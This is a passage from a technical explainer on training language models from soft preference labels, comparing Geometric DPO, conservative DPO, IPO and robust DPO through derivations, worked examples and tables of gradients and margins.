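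Uncorrected errors can be large. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the expected calibration error on a standard test of reward models was 26.7% for the baseline and 5.2% for the best model trained to predict probabilities. The test measured how closely the models' confidence matched their accuracy in judging responses as bad, normal or good, not how well they predicted the way a population would split. Thies and colleagues found a strong but imperfect correlation between reward models' calibration and their accuracy, so the most accurate model may not give the best probabilities.

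### Different pairs with the same probability

Even a perfectly calibrated p can assign the same number to very different situations. For example, three pairs of images might all receive 0.5. The first pair is two nearly identical pictures of a lighthouse, and raters don't care which one they get. The second is a garish abstract painting and a plain photograph, and half the raters love the painting while the other half dislike it. The third is two diagrams of a heart valve. Nine in ten people would prefer the correct diagram, but the reward model was not trained on anything similar and gives both the same score.

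| Pair | Recorded p | If the same person answers again | If a thousand people vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical lighthouses | 0.5 | The answer may well change | p stays near 0.5 |
| Loved and disliked painting | 0.5 | The answer stays the same | p stays near 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar diagrams | 0.5 | The answer usually stays the same | p rises to about 0.9 |

The differences appear only with further data, so a loss function that receives only p has to treat the three pairs alike. But the pairs need different responses. A developer can safely ignore the lighthouses and should collect votes on the diagrams. For the painting, the developer has to choose whom the model should serve, and might want the model to keep producing both kinds of picture or to ask the user.

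The probability p also leaves out how strong each person's preference is. Suppose 70% of people prefer image A to image B, 30% prefer B, and everyone reliably picks their favourite. The recorded p is then 0.7, however strongly each group feels. If both groups care equally, with a reward gap of 1 between their favourite and the other image, A's average reward is 0.4 higher than B's. If the gap is 0.1 for the majority and 5 for the minority, B's average reward is 1.43 higher than A's.

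Under the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability p partly reflects the strength of people's preferences, because people with weak preferences often pick the other output. But the logistic function flattens out, so strong and very strong preferences give almost the same probability. When the majority prefers A by 3 and the minority prefers B by 3, p is 0.68 and the average favours A by 1.2. Raising the minority's gap to 10 lowers p only to 0.67, while the average now favours B by 0.9. These averages assume that one person's reward of 3 is comparable with another's, which is open to dispute.

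*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) criticises earlier methods that adjust training for the intensity of a preference. These methods take the intensity from a reward model trained only on which response people chose, and the model cannot recover information that its training data never contained. The paper instead proposes asking people how much they would pay for the better response.

The painting's p of 0.5 would at least warn a developer that something was unusual. Real reward models often fail to provide even that warning. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two data sets of chatbot responses that retain the individual ratings. Excluding pairs for which no annotator had a strong preference, annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in one set and 24% of the 12,000 in the other.

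They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on this data and tested whether predicted probabilities near 0.5 identified the divided pairs. They measured this with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen divided pair has a predicted probability closer to 0.5 than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing scores 0.5, and the reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every individual rating instead of the majority verdict did not help. An AI judge also failed to distinguish divided pairs from agreed ones. On the first data set, it picked a winner in 74% of the divided pairs and 73% of the agreed ones.

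Reward models that predict the spread of opinion as well as the average did better, scoring between 0.55 and 0.65, which is still far from reliable detection. The tests used text and an 8-billion-parameter model, so image reward models may behave differently. However, the results weaken the case for reading a reward-based p of 0.9 as broad agreement and 0.6 as controversy.

### Pooling people who disagree

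The evidence is against treating disagreement as noise around a single correct answer, which could be averaged away without loss. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of the divided pairs by hand and found that length, complexity, an ambiguous prompt and similar factors influenced over 75% of the disagreements. Errors in a response played a part in only 14% of cases in one data set and 24% in the other. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four annotators who judged pairs of sentences and explained their answers. A classifier identified the annotator from one annotation 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It succeeded 96% of the time from the average of 50 annotations, which would not happen if the annotators differed only by random noise.

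Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as who the rater was. They prove that when a Bradley-Terry reward model is trained on the pooled choices of people who differ in stable ways, its rewards rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule, given unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly. An output's Borda count is its average probability of beating the alternatives. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) notes that the theorem determines only the order of the outputs, not the size of the gaps between them.

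Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The poorer minority badly needs that information. Mentioning the grant therefore has a high average value across all users but a low Borda count, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less.

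Borda count and average reward produce the same ranking if the hidden context amounts to noise with the same distribution for every output. They can produce different rankings when some outputs are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. The 70-to-30 example shows why, since two populations can cast identical votes even though their average rewards rank the outputs in opposite orders. The researchers do not treat average reward as the obviously right goal, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

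Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, carry the analysis over to DPO. They prove that the log-ratios DPO learns also follow the Borda order, and they show how this can promote mediocre outputs. Three equally large groups assign the following rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
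| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the medium summary beats either of the others with a pooled probability of 0.503, and the short summary beats the long one with a probability of exactly 0.5. DPO therefore ranks the medium summary first, although it has the lowest average reward and no group strongly favours it. Recording exact probabilities instead of binary labels doesn't prevent this, because the medium summary has a narrow lead in the probabilities too.

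Exact probabilities can be impossible to match. Suppose there are three equal groups of people, each with a firm ranking: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Matching each probability requires a margin of 0.69, for a total of 2.08. But a margin is the difference between two outputs' scaled log-ratios, so the three margins around the cycle must add up to zero. The best compromise is a margin of zero for every pair, which gives each a probability of 0.5 instead of two thirds. The general definition of p* allows this cycle of preferences, but the Bradley-Terry definition does not, since no single set of rewards can produce it.

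The Borda order also depends on which alternatives appear in the data, because it averages over them. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimating rewards for each group of respondents. Changing how often each answer option appeared in the comparisons could alter the ranking in 306 questions and the top answer in 136. A modest change was enough in half of the affected questions. A developer who adds more pairs of one type can therefore change which output ranks first, even if every preference probability is exact.

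If the data records that two answers came from the same person, researchers can estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, which is impossible with anonymous data. Shirali and colleagues use this estimate to add a correction to DPO. Their method relies on whether a person's answers are consistent, which is also what separates the lighthouses from the painting.

If every group labels every pair, training can recover the average reward, but it does so by discarding the disagreements that soft labels are meant to record. For example, if one group prefers A by 4 and another prefers B by 1, A leads by 1.5 on average. The pooled p for A is 0.63, which implies a margin of only 0.51. The alternative is to take one vote from each group and keep only the cases where the two votes agree. Both choose A 26.4% of the time and B 1.3% of the time. The ratio is about 20, its natural logarithm is about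 3, and dividing by the number of groups gives the correct average of 1.5. This works because multiplying the groups' odds adds their reward gaps, whereas averaging their probabilities does not.

The proof also shows that with more than three groups, any loss of the usual DPO form that reliably finds the best model for the average reward must discard every pair on which the groups disagree. In a test with three simulated groups that differed in their taste for length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained by DPO on pooled labels agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of pairs. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 71.7%. The gain is modest, and the researchers had to redraw simulated votes until all three groups agreed. Doing this with real raters would waste many labels, and the researchers suggest training a separate reward model for each group and averaging the scores instead.

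### Comparison with a binary label

The main reply to the objections above is that a binary label loses everything a pooled probability loses, and also discards the size of the split. Li and colleagues formalise this argument using a proper scoring rule, which grades forecasts so that an honest probability gets the best expected grade. Whenever people disagree on some pairs, reporting p* scores strictly better under such a rule than reporting 0 or 1. For example, if 70% of people prefer the winner, a label of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.30, compared with 0.21 for a label of 0.7.

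The proof concerns the true p*, but developers have only estimates of it. Under squared error, an estimate beats a label of 1 only if it is closer to p* than 1 is. For a p* of 0.7, any estimate between 0.4 and 1 is closer, so even a crude one is an improvement. For a p* of 0.95, the estimate must lie between 0.90 and 1. The VPO estimate of 0.80 after a 3-0 vote would then be worse than the binary label. Preference probabilities therefore help most on contested pairs and can do harm on clear ones if they are too close to 0.5.

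Training on contested pairs as if they had a winner can make a model worse. Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026), in *RA-DPO*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to detect sexist posts, using data with six human labels per post. DPO on 665 posts where the annotators split 3-3 lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 0.724 to 0.653. DPO on 554 posts with high agreement raised it to 0.800. Yet choosing posts by agreement and model uncertainty worked no better than choosing the same number at random from the full data, which suggests that a moderate share of contested pairs is harmless when mixed with clear ones.

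The probability also doesn't have to appear in the loss, because hard labels can be sampled from it during training. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared this approach with soft labels in image classification, not preference learning. A small network learned to sort 10,000 photographs, each labelled by many people, into ten categories. One version of the network trained on the full distribution of human labels. Another received a single label per photograph, redrawn from that distribution at the start of each pass through the data. The two versions have the same expected loss, because the average loss over random labels equals the loss on the average label.

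With full distributions, soft labels and redrawn hard labels performed almost identically. Their prediction errors, measured against the human distribution, were 0.510 and 0.505, compared with 0.728 for training on the majority label. With only 5 to 50 votes per image, the redrawn labels did slightly better than the soft ones in all 12 comparisons. Each comparison used five runs, too few for any difference to remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

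These results fit the ten-rater example in the previous section, where the damage came from discarding the minority's votes, not from using binary answers. It is less certain that redrawn labels would work as well for DPO. The classifier made 200 passes through its data, and freezing each label for 50 passes raised the error from 0.503 to 0.669. Preference training often makes only one pass, so each pair would get a single draw, and any averaging would have to happen across similar pairs.

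## How geometric averaging changes the loss

Geometric DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the winner's and loser's likelihoods with two weighted geometric averages of them. If everyone agrees, the winner's average is just the winner's likelihood, and if people split evenly, the two averages are identical. The averaging simplifies to multiplying the margin by 2p − 1.

### From blended likelihoods to one factor

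The ordinary mean of 2 and 8 is 5, and their geometric mean is 4, the square root of their product. A weighted geometric mean raises each number to a power before multiplying, with powers that add up to 1. Geometric DPO takes the powers from the preference probability p:

averaged winner = π(winner|x)^p × π(loser|x)^(1 − p) / Z_w(x)

averaged loser = π(winner|x)^(1 − p) × π(loser|x)^p / Z_l(x)

The derivation treats the normalising totals Z_w and Z_l as constants and drops them. The same averaging applies to the reference model's likelihoods.

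The DPO loss needs the log-ratio of trained to reference model for each blend. Write a for the winner's own log-ratio and b for the loser's. Taking a logarithm turns powers into multiples and products into sums, so the log-ratios of the blends are:

averaged winner: p × a + (1 − p) × b

averaged loser: (1 − p) × a + p × b

Subtracting the loser's line from the winner's leaves a with a coefficient of p − (1 − p), which is 2p − 1, and b with the same coefficient and a minus sign. The difference is therefore (2p − 1) × (a − b). Multiplying by β gives (2p − 1) × h, because h is β × (a − b), and the loss for one pair becomes:

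L(h) = −log σ( (2p − 1) h )

The factor 2p − 1 is the preference weight. It is 0 when p = 0.5, 0.5 when p = 0.75, and 1 when p = 1, which gives ordinary DPO.

In the worked example from the first section, the reference model gave the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −38, and the trained model gave them −38 and −41. With p = 0.7, the averaged winner has a log-probability of −39.4 under the reference model and −38.9 under the trained model, and the averaged loser has −38.6 and −40.1. The averaged log-ratios are therefore +0.5 and −1.5. They differ by 2, which is 0.4 times the original difference of 5. With β = 0.1, the quantity inside the logistic function falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.60.

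### The normalising terms

Z(x) cancels in ordinary DPO because it is the same for both outputs, but Z_w and Z_l are different totals. Z_w adds up the winner's blend over all pairs of possible outputs in which one is preferred to the other, and Z_l adds up the loser's blend over the same pairs. Keeping them would change the quantity inside the logistic function to:

(2p − 1) h − β × [ log( Z_w / Z_l ) − log( Z_w / Z_l for the reference model ) ]

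The extra term is zero before training, when the two models are identical. Dropping it assumes that the ratio of Z_w to Z_l stays at its starting value. But training is supposed to raise Z_w relative to Z_l by making preferred outputs more probable than the alternatives, so the assumption becomes less accurate the better training works.

When a prompt has only two possible outputs, each normalising total has a single term, equal to the blend it normalises. Both averaged likelihoods are then exactly 1, whatever probabilities the model assigns. If the normalising terms were kept, the loss would therefore never change and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

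*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* defends the step on practical grounds, noting that the totals are hard to estimate from samples and that researchers in deep reinforcement learning often make the same simplification. Lu and colleagues write out the terms in their appendix before dropping them, and reach the same formula with an additional scaling factor, gamma. Dropping them is a reasonable way to design a loss, but the resulting formula doesn't follow strictly from the averaging, so the case for Geometric DPO has to rest on how the final loss behaves.

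### A separate beta for each pair

The preference weight, 2p − 1, multiplies h, which already contains β. Geometric DPO is therefore ordinary DPO with a separate β for each pair, equal to the β the developer sets times (2p − 1). If the developer sets β to 0.3, a pair with p = 0.95 trains with a β of 0.27, a pair with p = 0.70 with 0.12, and a pair with p = 0.55 with 0.03.

β has two opposing effects on training, as Kruzhilov (2026) explains in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*. Geometric averaging gives contested pairs a smaller β, which can seem odd because a larger β normally holds the model closer to the reference, so the pairs with the weakest evidence appear to get the most freedom. Let D be the difference of log-ratios, so that h = β × D. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to D is −β × σ(−βD). The β in front scales every update, so a smaller β makes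 training slower. The β inside the logistic function determines how soon the updates fade, so a smaller β also makes training continue for longer.

Both effects appeared when Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter language model by plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The average D on held-out pairs was 16 with β = 0.0005, about 152 with β between 0.0025 and 0.003, and 22 with β = 0.075. Very small values of β barely changed the model, and large values made it stop changing early.

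The preference weight has the same two effects on a single pair, so a low p weakens the initial push and delays the point at which it fades. The developer can offset the weaker push by raising β for the whole run. In the language-model experiments, β was 0.3 for Geometric DPO and 0.1 for DPO on most data sets. At those settings, a pair with p = 2/3 trains exactly as it would under DPO. The initial push is stronger than under DPO for clearer pairs and weaker for more contested ones.

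Kruzhilov also describes an interpretation of β that suits a separate value for each pair, in which β equals the weight on the divergence penalty divided by the randomness in raters' choices. The data determine only this ratio. If the penalty stays fixed, a preference weight of 0.4 amounts to assuming that raters were 2.5 times as noisy on that pair, and a weight of 0.1 that they were ten times as noisy. A win reported by a noisy rater is weaker evidence that the winner is better, but the loss still treats it as a win and includes no report that the other response won.

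### Evenly split pairs: a loss of log 2 and no gradient

When the two outputs are equally preferred (p = 0.5), the preference weight is 0 and the logistic function of 0 is 0.5, so the loss is −log 0.5 = log 2, or about 0.69, at every margin. Both *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* and Lu and colleagues describe the loss as approaching zero when the outputs are about equally preferred, which does not match their own formula.

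| p | Preference weight | Loss at h = −2 | Loss at h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (DPO) | 1.0 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.95 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 1.17 | 0.37 |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | 0.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

As p falls towards 0.5, the loss moves towards 0.69, whether it started above or below that value. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly, the loss rises.

The gradient approaches zero as p approaches 0.5, but the loss does not. At p = 0.5 the loss is the same whatever the model does, so the model learns nothing from the pair. The Geometric DPO paper states this correctly in its gradient analysis, so its error about the loss affects the description and not the method. The error still matters to anyone monitoring a training run, because if a quarter of the pairs are exact ties, the average loss can't fall below 0.17, however well the model learns the rest.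 An average near 0.69 may mean that training has failed or that most of the pairs are near-ties.

Kruzhilov found a similar problem with β. The DPO loss also flattens towards log 2 as β approaches 0, and runs with different values of β can have matching losses but produce different models. One comparison used β values of 0.01 and 0.02, with learning rates chosen to compensate. The two runs had nearly identical losses on held-out pairs, but one model had moved about three times as far from the reference in KL divergence. *LSC-DPO* (2026), which proposes another way to control the strength of DPO's updates, also starts from the fact that the loss depends on β and D only through their product. In Geometric DPO, that product also includes the preference weight, so changing how p is estimated can change the loss without any change in the model.

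Under Geometric DPO, a tied pair (p = 0.5) has a flat loss, so it has no effect on training except to take up a place in the batch. If training on other pairs makes one of its outputs far more probable than the other, Geometric DPO does nothing to restore the balance, whereas conservative DPO would pull the margin back towards zero.

### How the gradient depends on the margin

For any other p, a training step on one pair changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

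β × (2p − 1) × σ( −(2p − 1) h ) × [ gradient of log π(winner|x) − gradient of log π(loser|x) ]

The bracketed term is the same as in DPO, but the gradient factor changes from 1 − σ(h), or equivalently σ(−h), to (2p − 1) × σ(−(2p − 1)h).

| Margin h | DPO | p = 0.95 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.772 | 0.276 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0 |
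| 2 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.124 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0 |

At the start of training, when every margin is 0, the factors behave as the method's designers intended. A clear pair with p = 0.95 keeps nine tenths of its gradient and a contested pair with p = 0.55 keeps one tenth, so it takes nine such contested pairs to match one clear pair.

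The order of the factors changes as margins grow. At h = 2, the factors for p = 0.95 and p = 0.70 are already slightly above DPO's. At h = 4, the pair with p = 0.70 has the largest factor in the table, and at h = 6 the pair with p = 0.55 overtakes it. Contested pairs start with a small factor, but it shrinks slowly because the preference weight also scales down the margin inside the logistic function. The loss for p = 0.55 at a margin of 6 equals the DPO loss at a margin of 0.6, which is typical of very early training.

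This happens because, for any p above 0.5, the loss has no minimum at a finite margin. The loss −log σ((2p − 1)h) keeps falling as the margin h grows, approaching zero only as h goes to infinity. A loss of 0.05 requires a margin of 3.0 under DPO, 3.3 with p = 0.95, 7.4 with p = 0.70 and 30 with p = 0.55. The margins that would make the model's implied preference probability equal to p are 2.94 for p = 0.95, 0.85 for p = 0.70 and 0.20 for p = 0.55. Reaching the same loss therefore takes a larger margin as p approaches 0.5, even though the margin that matches p gets smaller.

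Geometric averaging can coexist with a ceiling if another part of the loss supplies it. The researchers also applied it to IPO, which pulls the difference of log-ratios D towards a fixed target:

(2p − 1)² × ( D − 1/(2τ) )²

With τ = 0.1, IPO gives every pair the same target, D = 5, which acts as a ceiling. The averaging changes only how strongly each pair pulls D towards that target, with 0.16 of the full force at p = 0.70 and 0.01 at p = 0.55. The shared target depends on where the averaging is applied. If the blended likelihoods went straight into basic IPO, the target of 5 would apply to (2p − 1) × D, so D would have to reach 12.5 at p = 0.70 and 50 at p = 0.55. The published formula avoids this because it corresponds to averaging inside the soft-label version of IPO, where the target is already proportional to 2p − 1 and the two factors cancel.

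### The margin over a long run

The gradient factors show how hard each pair pushes at a given margin. Finding out how large the margin becomes requires adding up those pushes over time, and this is simple for a single pair. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) analyses a model in which each output has a fixed list of features and training adjusts one number per feature. In such a model, each step on a pair raises its margin by an amount proportional to its gradient factor. With small steps and a suitable unit of time, the margin follows:

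dh/dt = k × σ(−kh), where k = 2p − 1

DPO with a binary label is the case k = 1. Starting from h = 0, the time needed to reach a margin h is:

t = h/k + ( e^(kh) − 1 ) / k²

Solving this for h at several times gives the following margins, with the same learning rate and the same β in every column.

| Time t | Binary label | p = 0.95 | p = 0.70 | p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
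| 5 | 1.50 | 1.46 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 2.18 | 1.65 | 0.49 |
| 22 | 3.00 | 3.08 | 3.00 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 4.84 | 6.66 | 4.43 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 7.43 | 12.62 | 21.77 |

With p = 0.70, the smoothed margin is smaller than the binary one until about t = 22, when both are close to 3.0. After that it is larger, and the gap keeps widening. The margins cross at about t = 9 for p = 0.95 and t = 105 for p = 0.55. Late in training, the smoothed margin is roughly (1/k) × log(k²t), so it grows 2.5 times as fast as the binary margin for p = 0.70 and ten times as fast for p = 0.55. Smoothing therefore slows training at first and shifts its emphasis towards clear pairs, but it does not limit the margin.

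Kruzhilov reaches a related result for β by assuming that a pair stops moving once the slope of its loss falls below some small tolerance. The stopping point is then:

D = (1/β) × log( β/tolerance − 1 )

If β is no more than twice the tolerance, the pair never moves. D is largest when β is about 4.6 times the tolerance and falls beyond that. Kruzhilov's fitted tolerance was about 0.0006. If it applied to individual pairs in a Geometric DPO run with β = 0.1, only pairs with p below about 0.506 would not move, and pairs with p near 0.514 would eventually move furthest. These figures are rough because the tolerance comes from one training set-up and the formula assumes that training lasts until the updates fade, which for a nearly tied pair could take far longer than any developer would train.

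The effect also depends on the optimiser. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, where halving the gradient halves the step. Most developers use Adam or a variant, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Kruzhilov shows that this cancels a factor common to all updates, at least for the usual values of β. If every pair in a data set had p = 0.70, Adam would cancel the 0.4 in front of the gradient but not the 0.4 inside the logistic function. The margins would then start growing about as fast as they do with binary labels, instead of more slowly, and their growth would fade later. In a mixed data set, Adam can't cancel the differences between pairs, so clear pairs still count for more than contested ones.

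### How a loss without a ceiling can still help

Training time is finite, and the margins early in a run are close to sensible values. At t = 5, the implied preference probabilities are 0.56 for the pair with p = 0.55, 0.71 for p = 0.70 and 0.81 for p = 0.95. Binary labels would give all three pairs 0.82. The probabilities for the two contested pairs nearly match p, while the probability for the clear pair is still rising.

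The margin at first grows at a rate of k/2, so it is about kt/2 after time t. The margin that reproduces p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is close to 2k when p is not far above 0.5. The two are equal at about t = 4, whatever the value of k, which explains the match at this stage. A developer who stops training around then gets roughly the result of probability matching for contested pairs, even though the loss is not designed to produce it. By t = 22, the pair with p = 0.70 has an implied probability of 0.95, so the two no longer match.

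In practice, developers decide when to stop training by looking at the outputs. In the language-model experiments, the researchers kept the last four versions of each model saved before its answers began to exceed the length limit, then used an AI judge to choose the best. This selection suits a method that helps mainly earlier in a run. It also makes it harder to tell how much of any gain comes from the loss rather than the choice of when to stop.

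Another reason is that pairs in a real model share parameters, and the preference weight influences which pairs affect those parameters most. Suppose one pair favours a concise answer with p = 0.95, another favours a long-winded answer with p = 0.55, and a single parameter controls length. With binary labels, the two pairs have equal weight and opposite effects, so the best margin in favour of conciseness is 0. With preference weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the best margin is about 3.0, and the model learns to favour concise answers, as most readers do. The margin is finite because the contested pair's gradient is small but persists as the clear pair's gradient fades.

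Smoothing makes the model less sensitive to contested pairs, but enough of them leaning the same way can still determine what it learns. Nine pairs with p = 0.55 that favour the long-winded answer would cancel the clear pair and return the best margin to 0. Under DPO, one such pair would be enough.

Smoothing can remove a limit on the margin that binary labels would have provided, if similar pairs all lean the same way and nothing opposes them. In the second section's example of thousands of similar pairs with one rater each, the 30% of labels that favour the less popular response keep the best shared margin at 0.85. If an accurate reward model labels the same pairs instead, it labels the popular response the winner every time, with p = 0.70. Every pair then pushes the margin in the same direction, so the best shared margin is infinite. The 30% disagreement only lowers the preference weight,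 which weakens each push but never reverses it.

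## Matching the probability or weighting by it

Geometric DPO uses the preference probability p to weight each pair's influence on training. The main alternative, probability matching, uses p as a target. Training widens the margin until the model's implied preference probability equals p, and narrows it if that probability exceeds p. Conservative DPO is the standard probability-matching method.

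### A finite target for each pair

Conservative DPO weights the DPO loss for a pair by p, weights the loss for the same pair with its label reversed by 1 − p, and adds the two. This sum has the same form as the average loss over many binary labels in the second section. One pair with p = 0.70 therefore trains the model just as ten labels split 7 to 3 would, and the margin that minimises the loss is again log(p / (1 − p)).

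Eric Mitchell proposed the method in 2023 for data with mislabelled pairs and used one smoothing constant for the whole data set. The version used as an alternative to Geometric DPO gives each pair its own p, which can come from votes, an AI judge or a reward model.

IPO has a soft-label version too. It aims the difference of log-ratios, D, at a target that grows in proportion to 2p − 1:

( D − (2p − 1)/(2τ) )²

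Many papers write β for the penalty strength τ, and some print this target beside a margin that already includes β. Applying the target to that margin would make D ten times as large at β = 0.1. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies IPO's target to D itself, as does the table below.

| p | Target for D, conservative DPO, β = 0.1 | Target for D, soft-label IPO, τ = 0.1 |
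|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.70 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | no limit | 5.0 |

For contested pairs, the two columns differ by a constant factor of about four, which a developer could remove by changing τ. For clear pairs, the factor grows with p, so no single τ would remove it. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 16.5 to the target under conservative DPO but only 0.4 under IPO, so an overconfident label does more damage under conservative DPO.

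### The same first step, then opposite directions

Conservative DPO's training step has the same form as DPO's, with a gradient factor of p − σ(h). At a margin of 0, this factor is p − 0.5. Geometric DPO's factor there is (2p − 1) × 0.5, which is also p − 0.5. With the same β, the two methods therefore make the same first update on every pair in the data set, but their later updates differ.

| Margin h | p = 0.55, conservative | p = 0.55, geometric | p = 0.70, conservative | p = 0.70, geometric | p = 0.95, conservative | p = 0.95, geometric |
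|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.431 | 0.055 | 0.581 | 0.276 | 0.831 | 0.772 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 2 | −0.331 | 0.045 | −0.181 | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| 4 | −0.432 | 0.040 | −0.282 | 0.067 | −0.032 | 0.024 |

A negative factor makes the margin shrink. At h = 2, conservative DPO shrinks the margins of both contested pairs, while Geometric DPO still widens them. The clear pair's margin changes in much the same way under both methods until it approaches the target of 2.94.

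Contested pairs also get strong corrections under conservative DPO whenever their margin is far from the target, the margin that reproduces p. At h = −2, its factor for p = 0.55 is about eight times Geometric DPO's. Matching therefore makes small corrections to contested pairs only when their margin is near the target.

In the single-pair calculation from the previous section, with p = 0.70, conservative DPO reaches a margin of 0.57 at t = 5 and 0.84 at t = 22, and never passes its target of 0.85. Geometric DPO reaches 0.91 and 3.00 at the same times.

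Matching the probability also gives a different result from weighting by it when pairs compete for the same parameter. In the earlier example, where a clear pair favours a concise answer and a contested pair favours a long-winded one, Geometric DPO gave a best margin of about 3.0 for conciseness. Conservative DPO averages the two probabilities of preferring the concise answer, 0.95 and 0.45. The average is 0.70, which corresponds to a margin of 0.85.

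For an exact tie (p = 0.5), conservative DPO returns the margin to zero. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* treats these updates as wasted because either output is acceptable. That is reasonable if people are indifferent between the outputs, but if p = 0.5 only means that nobody has compared them, keeping the reference model's ranking seems the safer default.

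### Reversed labels and robust DPO

Robust DPO looks similar to conservative DPO but answers a different question. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each recorded label is a true preference that has been reversed with some probability ε, the flip rate. Their aim is to recover the result that training on the unreversed labels would have given. The loss for one recorded label is:

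[ −(1 − ε) log σ(h) + ε log σ(−h) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO adds the loss for the reversed label, while robust DPO subtracts it. On average over the random flips, this subtraction cancels the effect of the wrong labels, so the robust loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct labels.

Suppose that 80% of people prefer one style of answer, that one person labels each of many similar pairs, and that 10% of the labels then get reversed by accident. The share of labels favouring the popular style falls to 74%, and the three losses lead to different shared margins:

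| Loss | Implied preference probability | Best shared margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO, constant smoothing of 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.39 |

Constant smoothing makes the error worse here because the labels already contain the noise and the loss adds it again. Conservative DPO makes more sense when p estimates how people's preferences divide, and robust DPO when the labels are corrupted versions of the correct ones.

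Robust DPO depends on averaging over many labels. For a single label, its gradient factor never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 0.1, so the margin keeps growing and the loss falls without limit. If each pair had its own parameters, robust DPO's gradient would be larger than DPO's at the same margin and would never shrink to zero.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much less reward their method achieves than the best model, assuming a simplified model and data that cover the relevant outputs well. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the flip rate, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. At a flip rate of 0.3, a developer would need 6.25 times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as with clean labels. They assume in the theory that the flip rate is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

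*ROPO* (2024), which proposes another noise-tolerant loss, cites studies that put the share of incorrect or ambiguous preferences at 20% to 40%. A single flip rate for a whole data set does not distinguish mislabelled pairs from pairs on which people disagree.

### The case for matching

If p comes from a reward model through the Bradley-Terry formula, log(p / (1 − p)) is the reward gap. Conservative DPO's target margin then equals that gap, which is the relation the best model satisfies in the derivation of DPO. Geometric DPO has no target margin, so it has no comparable link to the RLHF objective.

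Fisch and colleagues make a stronger version of this argument in *Robust Preference Optimization*. Their method, reward model distillation, trains the margin to equal a reward model's gap by minimising the squared difference. They prove that this is equivalent to RLHF with the same reward model, provided the data are diverse enough. The policy therefore learns the reward model's mistakes too, and they point out that a reliable reward model is hard to get from noisy preferences.

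The same property appears in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which studies hidden influences in training data. The paper scores how well each pair agrees with a chosen prompt and turns the scores into soft labels. The prompt that produced the labels then minimises the conservative DPO loss, whatever pairs the data set contains. Matching therefore recovers the source of the labels, which is desirable only if that source is worth copying.

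### The 100-action bandit

The main argument against matching is that a model can represent preferences accurately and still produce poor outputs. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* illustrates this with a bandit problem, in which a learner picks one of 100 actions and receives a reward that changes linearly across the actions. The researchers sampled 500,000 training instances from a distribution with peaks at actions 20 and 70, and labelled pairs of actions using the Bradley-Terry model.

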